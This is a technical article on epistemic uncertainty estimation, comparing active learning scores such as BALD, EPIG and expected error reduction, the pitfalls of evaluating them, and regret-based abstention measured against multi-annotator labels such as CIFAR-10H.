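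BALD behaves this way because its formula contains no distribution of inputs, so it scores a strange input that will never recur the same way as one that resembles thousands of others. On a two-class problem with two-dimensional inputs, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD's accuracy fell as they enlarged the pool, because a larger pool contains more extreme inputs for it to choose. With 100,000 inputs in the pool, it did much worse than random choice. Enlarging the pool did not change the distribution its inputs came from, so distribution shift does not explain the drop.

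### Expected predictive information gain

Their alternative measures how much a label should reveal about other labels. Let $p_*(x_*)$ be the distribution of inputs on which the model will be used, and $y_*$ the unknown label of an input $x_*$ drawn from it. The expected predictive information gain (EPIG) is

$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_* \sim p_*}\Big[H(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\, H(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}, x, y)\Big].$$

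The bracket is the mutual information between the two labels, $I(y; y_* \mid x, x_*, \mathcal{D})$.

Suppose, for example, that 99% of future inputs are like B and 1% are corrupted scans, which we call O. The models also disagree about O, with half giving the positive label probability 1 and half giving the negative label probability 1. A model's prediction at O is independent of its prediction at B.

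| Candidate | BALD | Gain for an input like B | Gain for an input like O | EPIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| B | 0.92 bits | 0.86 bits | 0 bits | 0.85 bits |
| O | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.01 bits |

BALD selects the corrupted scan for labelling, while EPIG selects B, because B's label settles almost every prediction the model will have to make.

A label at $x$ can affect other predictions only through the information it provides about the model, so EPIG cannot exceed BALD under exact Bayesian updating. An input with no epistemic uncertainty is therefore never worth labelling, which supports the original argument for using active learning to test epistemic uncertainty estimates. But high epistemic uncertainty at an input does not guarantee that its label is useful.

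EPIG does not require retraining for each candidate. For a pair of inputs, each sampled model gives a probability for each combination of labels, and averaging these over the models gives the joint prediction. If the models that assign a higher probability to a positive label at $x$ also do so at $x_*$, then learning the first label helps to predict the second. But EPIG needs a calculation for every pair of candidate and sampled future input, while BALD needs only one for each candidate.

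When predictions are normal distributions, EPIG reduces to a simple formula, which *ALINE* (2025) and *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) use for comparison methods:

$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[-\tfrac12 \log(1 - \rho^2)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the labels at $x$ and $x_*$. The variance at $x$ does not appear on its own. An outlier may have an enormous variance and still score zero if it is uncorrelated with everything else.

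Bickford Smith and colleagues tested EPIG on three versions of MNIST:

| Version | Pool | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Curated | All ten digits equally often | Recognise all ten digits |
| Unbalanced | Digits 5 to 9 ten times as common as 0 to 4 | Recognise all ten digits, equally often |
| Redundant | All ten digits equally often | Tell 1s from 7s |

In the redundant version, the label for any digit other than 1 or 7 was just "neither". EPIG beat both BALD and random choice in all three versions. Its lead over BALD was clear in the first two and largest in the redundant version, where most of the pool was irrelevant. In these runs, EPIG had samples of the inputs that the model would face. It did about as well when it sampled from the pool instead, which is often the best option users have. On three smaller datasets, with random forests and with neural networks, EPIG beat or matched BALD.

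### Expected error reduction

The idea of valuing a label by its effect on other predictions is older than BALD. Roy and McCallum (2001), in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, wanted to choose the label that would leave the classifier with the lowest error on future inputs. Their method, expected error reduction, works as follows:

1. Take a candidate $x$ from the pool and suppose that its label is $y$.
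2. Add the pair to the training set and retrain.
3. Estimate the new classifier's average error over the rest of the pool.
4. Repeat for every possible label, and average the results using the current classifier's probabilities.
5. Do this for every candidate, and buy the label with the lowest expected error.

If $\hat r_{x,y}(x')$ is the estimated error at $x'$ after retraining with the pair $(x, y)$, the method picks the candidate that minimises

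$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x' \in P}\hat r_{x,y}(x'),$$

where $P$ is the pool. The sum over $x'$ makes this a measure of a label's effect on all future inputs, not of uncertainty at one.

In the earlier example, the model has an expected error of 50% at each of the inputs A, B and O before it gets a new label. The pool has the same mix as the future inputs. A label at A leaves the average error at 50%, a label at O lowers it to 49.5%, and a label at B lowers it to about 2.5%. A score computed from each input in isolation could not predict these differences, even if its epistemic estimates were perfect. Those estimates would correctly be highest at O, but the ideal choice also depends on how common similar inputs are and how much the label improves predictions at other inputs.

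*Active Learning with Selective Time-Step Acquisition for PDEs* (2025) explains when choosing inputs by disagreement alone is justified. A committee of models' disagreement at an input can stand in for expected error reduction if retraining on that input mainly removes disagreement at or near it. This approximation is reasonable when all inputs have about the same number of neighbours, but bad when the pool has many outliers.

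Roy and McCallum did not know the true label probabilities, so they used the classifier's own probabilities to estimate its future error. They admit that this may seem counter-intuitive. It favours labels that would make the classifier more certain, and a classifier can become more certain of something false. They argue that the most useful labels usually agree with what the classifier already predicts for most inputs. Their classifier was also badly overconfident, so they trained several copies on resampled data and averaged the predictions. In document classification, the method reached 85% of full performance with a quarter as many labels as a committee method needed.

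The main obstacle to expected error reduction is retraining. With 10,000 candidates and ten classes, choosing one example to label means retraining the classifier 100,000 times. Roy and McCallum could do this because their simple word-counting classifier learns from a new document by updating a few counts, but deep networks can't be updated that way. *Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction* (Mussmann, Reisler and colleagues, 2022) derives a Bayesian version that works with Monte Carlo dropout and avoids retraining for every candidate.

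EPIG avoids it too, and the two methods have nearly the same goal. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning*, show that choosing the candidate with the highest EPIG also minimizes the expected log loss on future inputs, calculated from the model's own predictions. They trace EPIG to work by David MacKay in 1992 and describe expected error reduction as its non-Bayesian form. According to *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022), the popular method BADGE approximates the information about parameters that BALD measures, and BAIT approximates EPIG, although neither was presented that way.

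EPIG also has weaknesses. Its joint score for a batch does not always have diminishing returns, so BatchBALD's guarantee for picking inputs one by one does not apply. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal also expect it to do no better than BALD when a network can still learn useful general features, such as how to detect edges, from irrelevant images. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that the form of EPIG used with Gaussian processes does not account for what a label reveals about the model's hyperparameters, such as how quickly the curve varies. Early in training, these hyperparameters may matter more than any single prediction.

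### Models that need no retraining

Some recent models avoid the retraining problem. A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on many synthetic tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to predict, the network outputs predictions without changing its weights. *Active In-Context Learning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies standard acquisition functions to such models.

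*When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) uses them to compute EPIG by trying out labels. For each candidate row and each possible label, the method adds the row to the input and records how the predictions on up to 256 future rows change. This needs no ensemble or posterior over weights. It measures how much new data would change the predictions, which is close to the definition of epistemic uncertainty, but it relies on the network responding correctly to new rows. The method scores only 64 candidates per round to limit computation.

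Frey compared ten acquisition rules on twenty datasets, acquiring up to 100 labels in batches of ten. The EPIG rule gave the best predictions after 100 labels, with an average Cohen's kappa (accuracy corrected for chance agreement) of 0.578. For the first 40 labels, however, a rule that spreads its choices across the more uncertain half of the pool was clearly ahead, and EPIG overtook it only at about 60. Frey's explanation is that a model with very few labelled rows makes uninformative predictions, so its response to a hypothetical label is unreliable too. Epistemic estimates may therefore be least trustworthy early in active learning, when the model has few labels.

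The same approach can target quantities other than labels. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) adapts it to estimate how a treatment's effect varies from person to person. For this task, a useful measurement must reduce uncertainty about the effect, not just the outcome.

Frey also tried a much simpler rule, which finds the future rows on which the model is least certain and requests the label of the pool row nearest to each. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from EPIG's, and on the larger datasets a run took 18 seconds instead of 145. The simple rule uses only total uncertainty and distance, so most of EPIG's benefit in this study may have come from targeting the rows on which the model would be used, rather than from separating epistemic uncertainty from chance.

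## Whether savings in labels show that an estimate is good

A method that reaches a target accuracy with fewer labels saves money whatever the reason. Its final accuracy depends partly on the epistemic uncertainty estimate it used to choose the labels, but also on the network that learns from them, how well researchers tuned that network, how many labels it started with and how many it acquired at a time. The saving alone therefore does not show that the estimate is accurate.

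### Better predictions from the same labels

Let $A(f, s)$ be the accuracy of predictor $f$, averaged over all rounds, when score $s$ chooses its labels. Suppose a deep ensemble $e$ that chooses labels by its own score $s_e$ beats a single network $b$ that uses a simpler score $s_b$. The ensemble's lead, $A(e,s_e)-A(b,s_b)$, is the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{A(e,\text{random})-A(b,\text{random})}_{\text{better predictor}}+\underbrace{\big[A(e,s_e)-A(e,\text{random})\big]-\big[A(b,s_b)-A(b,\text{random})\big]}_{\text{better choice of labels}}.$$

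Only the savings that come from a better choice of labels could reflect the quality of the uncertainty estimate. Measuring those savings requires also running the ensemble on randomly chosen labels.

Hofman and colleagues included this control in their benchmark, *probly*. They ran each method with its own score, with random choice, and with two simple scores computed from its predicted probabilities. The first, margin sampling, labels the inputs with the smallest gap between the two most probable classes. The second, least-confidence sampling, labels the inputs whose most probable class has the lowest probability. Both scores measure total uncertainty and can be computed from a single network.

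On CIFAR-10, each run started with 1,000 labelled images and added 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

| Predictor | How it chose labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | Random | 0.794 |
| Single network | Margin | 0.815 |
| Ensemble of ten | Epistemic uncertainty | 0.843 |
| Ensemble of ten | Total uncertainty | 0.843 |

The ensemble beat the single network with margin sampling by 0.028. Hofman and colleagues report that ensembles trained on randomly chosen labels matched the single network with margin sampling. If those ensembles scored about 0.815, the better predictor accounts for 0.021 of the lead, or three quarters, and a better choice of labels for only 0.007. Even the 0.007 is not evidence for the epistemic estimate, because choosing labels by total uncertainty worked just as well.

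A weak predictor can also make an estimate look worse than it is. An evidential network averaged 0.622 on the same task, far below the single network with labels chosen at random. Its uncertainty estimate may have led to a poor choice of labels, or the network may learn poorly from any few thousand images.

### Tuning, starting labels and batch size

*Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (Lüth, Bungert and colleagues, 2023) describes a "validation paradox". Someone with a new unlabelled dataset cannot compare several acquisition functions on it without labelling data for each one, and active learning is meant to reduce labelling. They have to choose one based on results from other datasets, which are a poor guide if they come from a narrow range of conditions.

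Lüth and colleagues found that earlier studies usually tested balanced datasets with a single starting budget and little variation in batch size. Most did not report tuning their classifiers, and few compared active learning with other ways of using unlabelled data. *nnActive* (2025) identifies four pitfalls in studies of 3D medical scans, including testing in too few settings.

To avoid these problems, Lüth and colleagues used five image datasets. They developed their approach on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes are rare, then applied it to photographs of skin lesions (ISIC-2019) and images from traffic cameras (MIO-TCD). For most datasets, the starting set and each batch contained 5, 25 or 100 labels per class. They compared random choice with four acquisition functions: entropy, BALD, Core-Set (which spreads its choices over the data) and BADGE (which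 combines uncertainty with variety). They trained some networks from scratch, some after pretraining on the unlabelled images, and some with a semi-supervised method that learns from both labelled and unlabelled images.

A method that seems to save labels may just have a better-tuned network. Lüth and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate, weight decay and image augmentation, once per experiment. Their network trained from scratch then reached about 44% accuracy with 200 labels, while the networks in an earlier study had needed 1,000. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their tuned networks did better with labels for randomly chosen images than recently published acquisition methods had. The fivefold difference somewhat overstates the benefit of tuning, because they tuned on a validation set five times the size of the starting set, and those labels cost money too.

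Batch size can change whether the same uncertainty estimator looks good. On CIFAR-100, BALD with a pretrained network did worse than random choice when it acquired 500 labels at a time, but about as well as random choice when it acquired fewer. Batch size hardly affected the other acquisition functions. Large batches cannot be the whole explanation, because BALD helped in runs that started with 5,000 labels and acquired 5,000 at a time. Lüth and colleagues leave open how batch size and performance interact.

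On the traffic images, one of two datasets held back from development, BALD with pretraining and entropy without it both did worse than random choice, which was unexpected given the development results. BADGE did no worse than random in any setting. Active learning generally helped most when some classes were rare. A score that found more examples of the rare classes could save labels on such datasets, even if its epistemic estimates were poor.

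The saving in labels also depends on how the network is trained. Networks trained with pretraining or the semi-supervised method gained less from active learning than networks trained from scratch. An acquisition function can therefore look valuable mainly because the experiment left out a more efficient way to learn from unlabelled data.

### The baseline to beat

Beating random choice is only weak evidence that an estimate is good. *Is margin all you need?* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared margin sampling with many other methods on 69 tabular datasets. One setting started with 100 labels and added 50 per round. After three rounds, margin sampling without pretraining had beaten random choice on all 38 datasets where the difference was statistically significant, and BALD on all 37 where that difference was significant. No method was clearly better than margin sampling in any setting.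 Its average gain over random choice was only 1–3%, so a new method could beat random choice by a similar amount without improving on this simple formula.

BALD's average gain over random choice was near zero or negative. This might be due to dropout rather than to epistemic uncertainty as a target, since the total entropy of dropout predictions did no better than random choice either.

*Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) argues that margin sampling can be less efficient than labelling examples chosen at random when the data have many features. Its tabular experiments used datasets with at least 100 features and excluded every example that a linear classifier could not fit, so noisy labels do not explain the result. A fair test therefore needs both random choice and margin sampling as baselines.

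Hofman and colleagues included both in their tabular experiments. The Letter dataset has 20,000 examples of capital letters described by numerical features, and its runs started with 1,000 labels and added 1,000 in each of ten rounds. The RandomRBF dataset has a million synthetic examples in five classes, and its runs started with 100 labels and added 100 in each of 15 rounds. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

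| Method | Letter, epistemic | Letter, total | RandomRBF, epistemic | RandomRBF, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.655 | 0.822 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.783 | 0.857 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.956 | 0.960 | 0.837 | 0.858 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.955 | 0.956 | 0.316 | 0.435 |

| Single-network baseline | Letter | RandomRBF |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.934 | 0.875 |
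| Margin sampling | 0.959 | 0.890 |
| Margin sampling with label smoothing | 0.971 | 0.893 |

Hofman and colleagues conclude that on tabular data, no method beat the base model with margin sampling, and most did worse than the base model with random choice. That is true of RandomRBF, apart from a tiny gain with label smoothing. None of the methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty matched random choice there. But on Letter, most methods beat random choice, and a few were slightly ahead of margin sampling.

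Label smoothing had the highest score on both datasets, though its lead on RandomRBF is within the variation between runs. It trains a single network on softened labels, for example by giving the recorded class a probability slightly below 100% and sharing the rest among all the classes. It produces no epistemic estimate, so a method can save labels without one.

Total uncertainty beat epistemic uncertainty for nearly every method on RandomRBF, often by a wide margin. Differences between predictors probably don't explain this, because each comparison uses the same kind of model and changes only the score.

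### Bias from choosing the training data

Active learning picks unusual or difficult inputs more often than they occur in practice, so the average loss on the labelled set is a biased estimate of the average loss on future inputs. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) reviewed the 15 most-cited peer-reviewed papers that applied active learning to images and cited the first test of BALD with deep networks. Only two mentioned this bias, and neither corrected it.

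Suppose a pool has 90 typical scans, each with a loss of 0.1, and 10 unusual scans, each with a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.19. If an acquisition function picks an unusual scan half the time, the expected loss on the scan it picks is 0.55.

Farquhar and colleagues correct the bias by giving less weight to inputs that the acquisition function was likely to pick. For a pool of $N$ inputs, of which $M$ get labels, the weight of the $m$-th choice is

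$$v_m = 1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right),$$

where $q_m$ is the probability of picking that input from those still unlabelled. Random choice gives every input a weight of 1. If the acquisition function picks a single scan in the example, a typical scan has a weight of 1.8 and an unusual one 0.2. The expected weighted loss is $0.5 \times 1.8 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 1 = 0.19$, as it should be. The correction requires every unlabelled input to have some chance of being picked, so a rule that always takes the highest score needs some added randomness.

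In linear regression, training with the weights gave clearly better predictions. With a Bayesian neural network on a noisy, unbalanced version of MNIST, it removed the bias but made predictions slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues explain this by overfitting. An overfitted network has a lower loss on its training data than on new data, while difficult training examples raise the training loss. These effects partly cancel out, so the bias toward difficult examples helps to prevent overfitting.

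Some of a neural network's accuracy may therefore come from training on difficult examples, and any score that favours such examples could provide the same benefit. The effect was small in these experiments, so it is unlikely to explain a large saving in labels. In a linear model, the uncorrected bias could instead make a good estimate look less useful than it is.

### Replies in defence of epistemic uncertainty

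Hofman and colleagues caution that "an acquisition strategy can only be as good as the estimate it relies on". If dropout estimates epistemic uncertainty badly, its poor result on RandomRBF does not show that an accurate estimate would also do badly. This is a fair defence of epistemic uncertainty as a target. However, saving labels does not show that an estimate is accurate, because label smoothing and margin sampling save labels without estimating epistemic uncertainty.

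They also suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is useful because it is high near class boundaries, where even noisy labels help. For example, two equally plausible models might disagree about where a boundary lies, so that for an input between their two boundaries, one predicts a 70% chance of being positive and the other predicts 30%. One label there is mostly noise, but ten labels from similar inputs would identify the better model about 90% of the time.

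An accurate epistemic estimate would also show that these labels are useful, because the mutual information at the input is 0.12 bits. An estimate would fail to show this only if the models agreed too much. If every network in an ensemble puts the boundary in the same wrong place, the ensemble's mutual information there is close to zero, while its total uncertainty is close to the maximum. Selecting labels by total uncertainty would then reveal the mistake. The lead of total uncertainty on RandomRBF may therefore be partly due to poor epistemic estimates. On CIFAR-10, where few images are ambiguous, the two kinds of score did about equally well.

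Results from a single dataset are also weak evidence, as Hofman and colleagues stress. With total uncertainty, Monte Carlo dropout did better on Letter than every other uncertainty method in the table, but worse on RandomRBF than both the ensemble and the credal wrapper.

The ranking of methods also changes with the task. In the same benchmark, a deep ensemble was slightly better than a single network at abstention on ImageNet, with an area under the accuracy-rejection curve of 0.935 against 0.927 (higher is better). Its lead was larger when detecting images from very different datasets, with an AUROC of 0.820 against 0.779. The two evidential methods did worse than the single network on both tests.

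The credal wrapper allows a closer comparison because it uses the same trained networks as the deep ensemble. Its epistemic score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the credal set. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, this score detected images from very different datasets with an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.928 for mutual information. But when the scores were used to choose CIFAR-10 images to label, average accuracy was 0.837 with the credal score and 0.843 with mutual information. A score that is better at detection can therefore be worse at choosing images to label, even when both scores come from the same type of ensemble.

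### Holding the predictor fixed

Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty for Active Learning on Graphs*, came close to isolating the effect of the uncertainty score. They studied the task of classifying the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. They made artificial networks of 100 nodes in seven classes and gave a Bayesian classifier the exact process that generated them. They kept the classifier the same and changed only the score used to choose the next node to label. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty did significantly better than choosing by total uncertainty, by aleatoric uncertainty or at random.

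Their epistemic score has an exact meaning. If $y_i$ is the true label of node $i$ and $y_{\text{rest}}$ the true labels of all the other unlabelled nodes, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(y_i \mid y_{\text{rest}})}{p(y_i)} = \frac{p(y_{\text{rest}} \mid y_i)}{p(y_{\text{rest}})}.$$

The left side is the epistemic score, which measures how much more probable the node's true label becomes once the other labels are known. The right side measures how much learning the node's label raises the probability of the correct labels elsewhere. If a node's true label has a probability of 0.5 now and would have 0.99 given the other labels, the score is 1.98. If the probability would stay at 0.5, the score is 1, and learning the label does not make the correct labels of the other nodes any more probable.

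The score uses true labels that no real system would have, so the experiment shows that epistemic uncertainty is a good target, but not that anyone can estimate it well enough. The score's advantage also shrank when the classifier used a slightly wrong model of the network that ignored missing links.

On real networks, choosing labels by existing uncertainty estimates generally worked no better than choosing them at random. Fuchsgruber and colleagues acquired one label at a time, which rules out problems with batches. On the citation network CoraML, a dropout model averaged 64.9% accuracy when it acquired labels at random and 59.2% when it chose them by epistemic uncertainty. Both figures come from the same kind of predictor, so the difference is due to how the labels were chosen. Some of the estimators that failed here had worked well for OOD detection in earlier studies.

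A stricter experiment would vary the accuracy of an estimate while keeping its target and the predictor the same:

1. Generate data from a known process that is simple enough to compute the exact posterior and the mutual information at every input.
2. Use the exact Bayesian classifier for all predictions, with the same starting labels in every run.
3. Acquire one label at a time, using the exact mutual information in some runs and estimates from an ensemble or from dropout in others. The ensemble and the dropout network only choose inputs and never make the predictions being scored.
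4. Add runs in which the exact values are increasingly noisy, along with runs that use random choice and margin sampling.
5. Compare the labels needed to reach a given accuracy with how closely each estimate's ranking of inputs matches the exact one.

Savings in labels would be good evidence of accuracy in that setting if more accurate estimates consistently saved more labels, but not if a badly wrong estimate saved as many as the exact values of mutual information. Margin sampling might also save more labels than the exact values, which would suggest that mutual information is the wrong target. The same experiment could then use exact EPIG, or the true regret at each input, instead.

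On real data, researchers can hold the type of predictor fixed but cannot check the estimates against exact values. They could compute every score from one ensemble's predictions, use each score to choose which inputs to label, retrain the ensemble with the same settings on each resulting set of labels, and compare the results with random choice. This would show which score is best for choosing inputs to label, but a score could still do well by ranking inputs usefully, even if it did not estimate epistemic uncertainty accurately.

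## Measuring reducible error directly and comparing the tasks with it

Researchers who know the true outcome probabilities can test an epistemic estimate without a surrogate task. They can compute the regret at each input, which is the part of the expected error that a perfect predictor would avoid, and check whether the estimate is high where the regret is high. Researchers can approximate this check with datasets in which many people label each image.

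### Regret under log loss

Suppose the true probability of outcome $y$ is $p(y)$ and the model predicts $q(y)$. The log loss is $-\log_2 q(y)$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. Its expected value, the risk, splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y)}_{\text{risk}} = \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{lowest possible}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{regret}}.$$

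The regret is zero when the prediction equals the true distribution and positive otherwise. Three cases with two classes show how it differs from the risk:

| True probability of a positive | Predicted probability | Risk | Lowest possible risk | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

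The model makes the same prediction and has the same risk in the first two cases, but better knowledge would reduce that risk only in the second.

For a Bayesian predictor, mutual information is the expected value of this regret. The posterior supplies candidates $p_1, \dots, p_M$ for the true distribution, and the model predicts their average $\bar p$. If candidate $m$ is the true one, the regret is $\sum_y p_m(y)\log_2\big(p_m(y)/\bar p(y)\big)$. Averaging over equally probable candidates gives

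$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_y p_m(y)\log_2\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m) = I.$$

At input B, where two models predict 0.99 and 0.01, the regret is 0.92 bits whichever model is right. At an input where they predict 0.7 and 0.99, the mutual information is 0.14 bits, but the regret is 0.10 bits if the first model is right and 0.19 bits if the second is. Even an exact Bayesian estimate therefore matches the regret only on average, and only if the posterior gives each model the right probability.

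Other losses lead to other epistemic scores, which Franc and Paplhám (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, derive in the same way:

| Loss | Regret at an input | Expected regret of a Bayesian predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Divergence of the prediction from the true distribution | Mutual information |
| Squared | Squared distance between the predicted and true means | Variance of the models' means |
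| 0/1 | Probability of the likeliest class minus that of the chosen class | Average of the models' highest probabilities minus the highest averaged probability |

Regret depends on the choice of loss. If an image has a 0.9 probability of being a cat and the model predicts 0.55, the log-loss regret is 0.42 bits, but the 0/1 regret is zero because the model still chooses the most likely class.

### Abstaining on high regret

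Chow's rule abstains where the expected error exceeds the cost of abstaining. Franc and Paplhám replace the expected error with the expected regret. Let $E(x)$ be the expected regret at $x$, $\delta$ the cost of abstaining, and $a(x)$ equal to 1 where the model answers and 0 where it abstains. The average cost is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a(x)\,E(x) + (1-a(x))\,\delta\big],$$

so the best policy answers wherever $E(x)$ is at most $\delta$. The best answer itself does not change, because regret subtracts the error of the ideal predictor, which does not depend on what the model predicts.

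The two rules differ on noisy inputs. Chow's rule makes the same decision at inputs A and B. The regret rule always answers at A, where both models predict 0.5, but abstains at B if the penalty for abstaining is less than 0.92 bits.

Answering a question that is a coin toss makes sense if nobody else could do better. Suppose that abstaining passes the input to an expert who knows the true probabilities but cannot foresee the outcome, and who charges a fee $\delta$. Calling the expert gives the lowest possible expected loss plus $\delta$, while the model's own answer gives the same lowest loss plus the model's regret. The expert is therefore worth calling only if the regret exceeds $\delta$. Chow's rule suits a fallback with the same total of expected loss and fee for every input, such as an expert who is always right and charges a fixed fee.

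Franc and Paplhám tested the rule on simulated data, fitting cubic curves to points whose noise grew from left to right. They ranked inputs by expected regret, by total uncertainty, or by the noise level alone, and measured the average regret on the accepted inputs over all coverages. Over 3,000 trials, expected regret did best at every training-set size. With few training points, total uncertainty did almost as well, because missing knowledge made up most of it. With many points, total uncertainty did no better than the noise level. The result confirms the theory, but in a setting where the exact posterior was available and the epistemic estimate was therefore exact.

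### A score between total uncertainty and regret

A user may want to limit both the risk and the regret. Paplhám and colleagues asked which policy answers the most inputs while keeping the average risk on them below one limit and the average regret below another. Let $A(x)$ now be the lowest possible risk at $x$ (the true aleatoric part) and $E(x)$ the actual regret (the true epistemic part). They proved that every optimal policy answers where

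$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) \le \tau,$$

for some threshold $\tau$ and some weight $\lambda$ between ½ and 1. The theorem assumes that the average risk and regret are finite and that ties in the score have probability zero.

The proof is easiest to follow when both limits apply to totals over all inputs, counting zero for those the model rejects. Each limit gets a price, $\nu_r \ge 0$ for risk and $\nu_\gamma \ge 0$ for regret, which is zero if the limit does not restrict the policy. Answering $x$ gains one unit of coverage and adds $A(x)+E(x)$ to the risk and $E(x)$ to the regret. It is worthwhile when

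$$\nu_r\,A(x) + (\nu_r+\nu_\gamma)\,E(x) < 1.$$

Dividing by $2\nu_r+\nu_\gamma$ makes the two weights add up to 1 and gives

$$\lambda = \frac{\nu_r+\nu_\gamma}{2\nu_r+\nu_\gamma}.$$

If only the risk limit matters, $\nu_\gamma$ is zero and $\lambda$ is ½, so the policy ranks inputs by total uncertainty, as Chow's rule does. If only the regret limit matters, $\lambda$ is 1 and the policy ranks them by regret. The weight on regret is never less than the weight on the aleatoric part, because regret counts towards both limits. Limiting averages over the accepted inputs, or minimizing risk or regret at a required coverage, leads to the same family of policies.

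Two images from the paper's appendix show what $\lambda$ changes. The first is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, so $A$ is 1 bit and $E$ is 0. The second is certainly a cat, but the model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so $A$ is 0 and $E$ is 0.86 bits.

| $\lambda$ | Score of the ambiguous image | Score of the clear cat | Rejected first |
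|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | Ambiguous image |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.65 | Clear cat |
| 1 | 0 | 0.86 | Clear cat |

The order changes at a $\lambda$ of about 0.54, so even a slightly higher weight on regret can matter. A system that estimates both parts well could serve any of these users by changing one weight.

### Repeated labels as a stand-in for the truth

On real images, the share of people who choose each class is the closest approximation to the true probabilities. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. Each of 2,571 paid participants sorted 200 images into the ten classes. Peterson and colleagues argue that the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, estimates the outcome probabilities better than a single label, which assigns every other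 class probability zero.

Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Is one annotation enough?*, assembled ten image datasets with repeated labels, known as DCIC, on subjects that include plankton and trees. They differ greatly in how many labels each image has and how often people agree:

| Dataset | Average labels per image | Labels that match the majority |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 51 | 95% |
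| Benthic | 4.5 | 83% |
| Treeversity#6 | 35 | 67% |
| Pig | 7.3 | 65% |

A third source, APPA-REAL, contains photographs of faces with several guesses of each person's age. Paplhám and colleagues treat the guesses as a distribution over whole years and measure the error in years.

Computing the regret is then simple. If 45 of 50 people call an image a cat and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, the regret is the 0.42 bits calculated above.

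When an image has few labels, chance variation in the votes can look like regret. Suppose an image is equally likely to be labelled as either of two classes, and a perfect model predicts 0.5. Four voters will all agree one time in eight, and the model's regret will then appear to be 1 bit. Averaged over all possible votes, the apparent regret is 0.22 bits with four voters but only about 0.015 bits with fifty. The measurements on CIFAR-10H are therefore much more reliable than those on Benthic, where even a perfect model may appear to have regret on ambiguous images.

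Some problems would remain even with more voters. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) argues that the CIFAR-10H distributions could mislead because each person gives only a top choice. If everyone thinks an image is 70% likely to be a cat, everyone votes "cat" and the distribution gives "cat" 100%. The votes also depend on how researchers collect them. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) points out that CIFAR-10H had no time limit and excluded participants who failed attention checks, which kept disagreement low. Hurried workers would have produced different "true" probabilities for the same images, which would have changed a model's measured regret.

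### Ranking the same methods by each task

Paplhám and colleagues first compared the tasks on a simulated curve for which they could compute every ideal score exactly. One stretch of the curve oscillates quickly, another has few training points, and a third has noisy outcomes. For each task, they marked the 20% of inputs with the highest ideal scores. Of the inputs marked for abstention or regret, only 26% were marked for both. For any other pair of tasks, the overlap was at most 35%. Poor estimation cannot explain the disagreement, because the scores were exact.

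They then tested fourteen methods on CIFAR-10, using implementations from Hofman and colleagues' *probly* library. The networks were trained on one label per image, and the reference probabilities came from CIFAR-10H. The abstention and regret scores are normalised, so 0 means the best possible ordering and 1 means a random one. Ranks among the fourteen methods are in brackets.

| Method | Regret, log loss (lower is better) | Abstention, log loss (lower is better) | Near OOD detection, AUROC | Active learning, accuracy |
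|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.153 (1) | 0.058 (1) | 0.861 (5) | 0.807 (3) |
| SWAG | 0.246 (2) | 0.288 (2) | 0.822 (11) | 0.798 (4) |
| MFVI | 0.375 (4) | 0.380 (3) | 0.831 (9) | 0.623 (14) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.478 (8) | 0.495 (7) | 0.902 (1) | 0.831 (1) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.540 (10) | 0.573 (10) | 0.834 (8) | 0.786 (5) |

SWAG samples networks from a distribution fitted to snapshots of a single training run. It ranked second at finding regret but eleventh at near OOD detection. The deep ensemble ranked first at detection and active learning but eighth at finding regret.

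The next table gives the rank correlation between each task's ranking of the methods and the regret ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The DCIC column gives the median over five datasets. Paplhám and colleagues left out three other datasets because retraining the networks changed the regret rankings too much.
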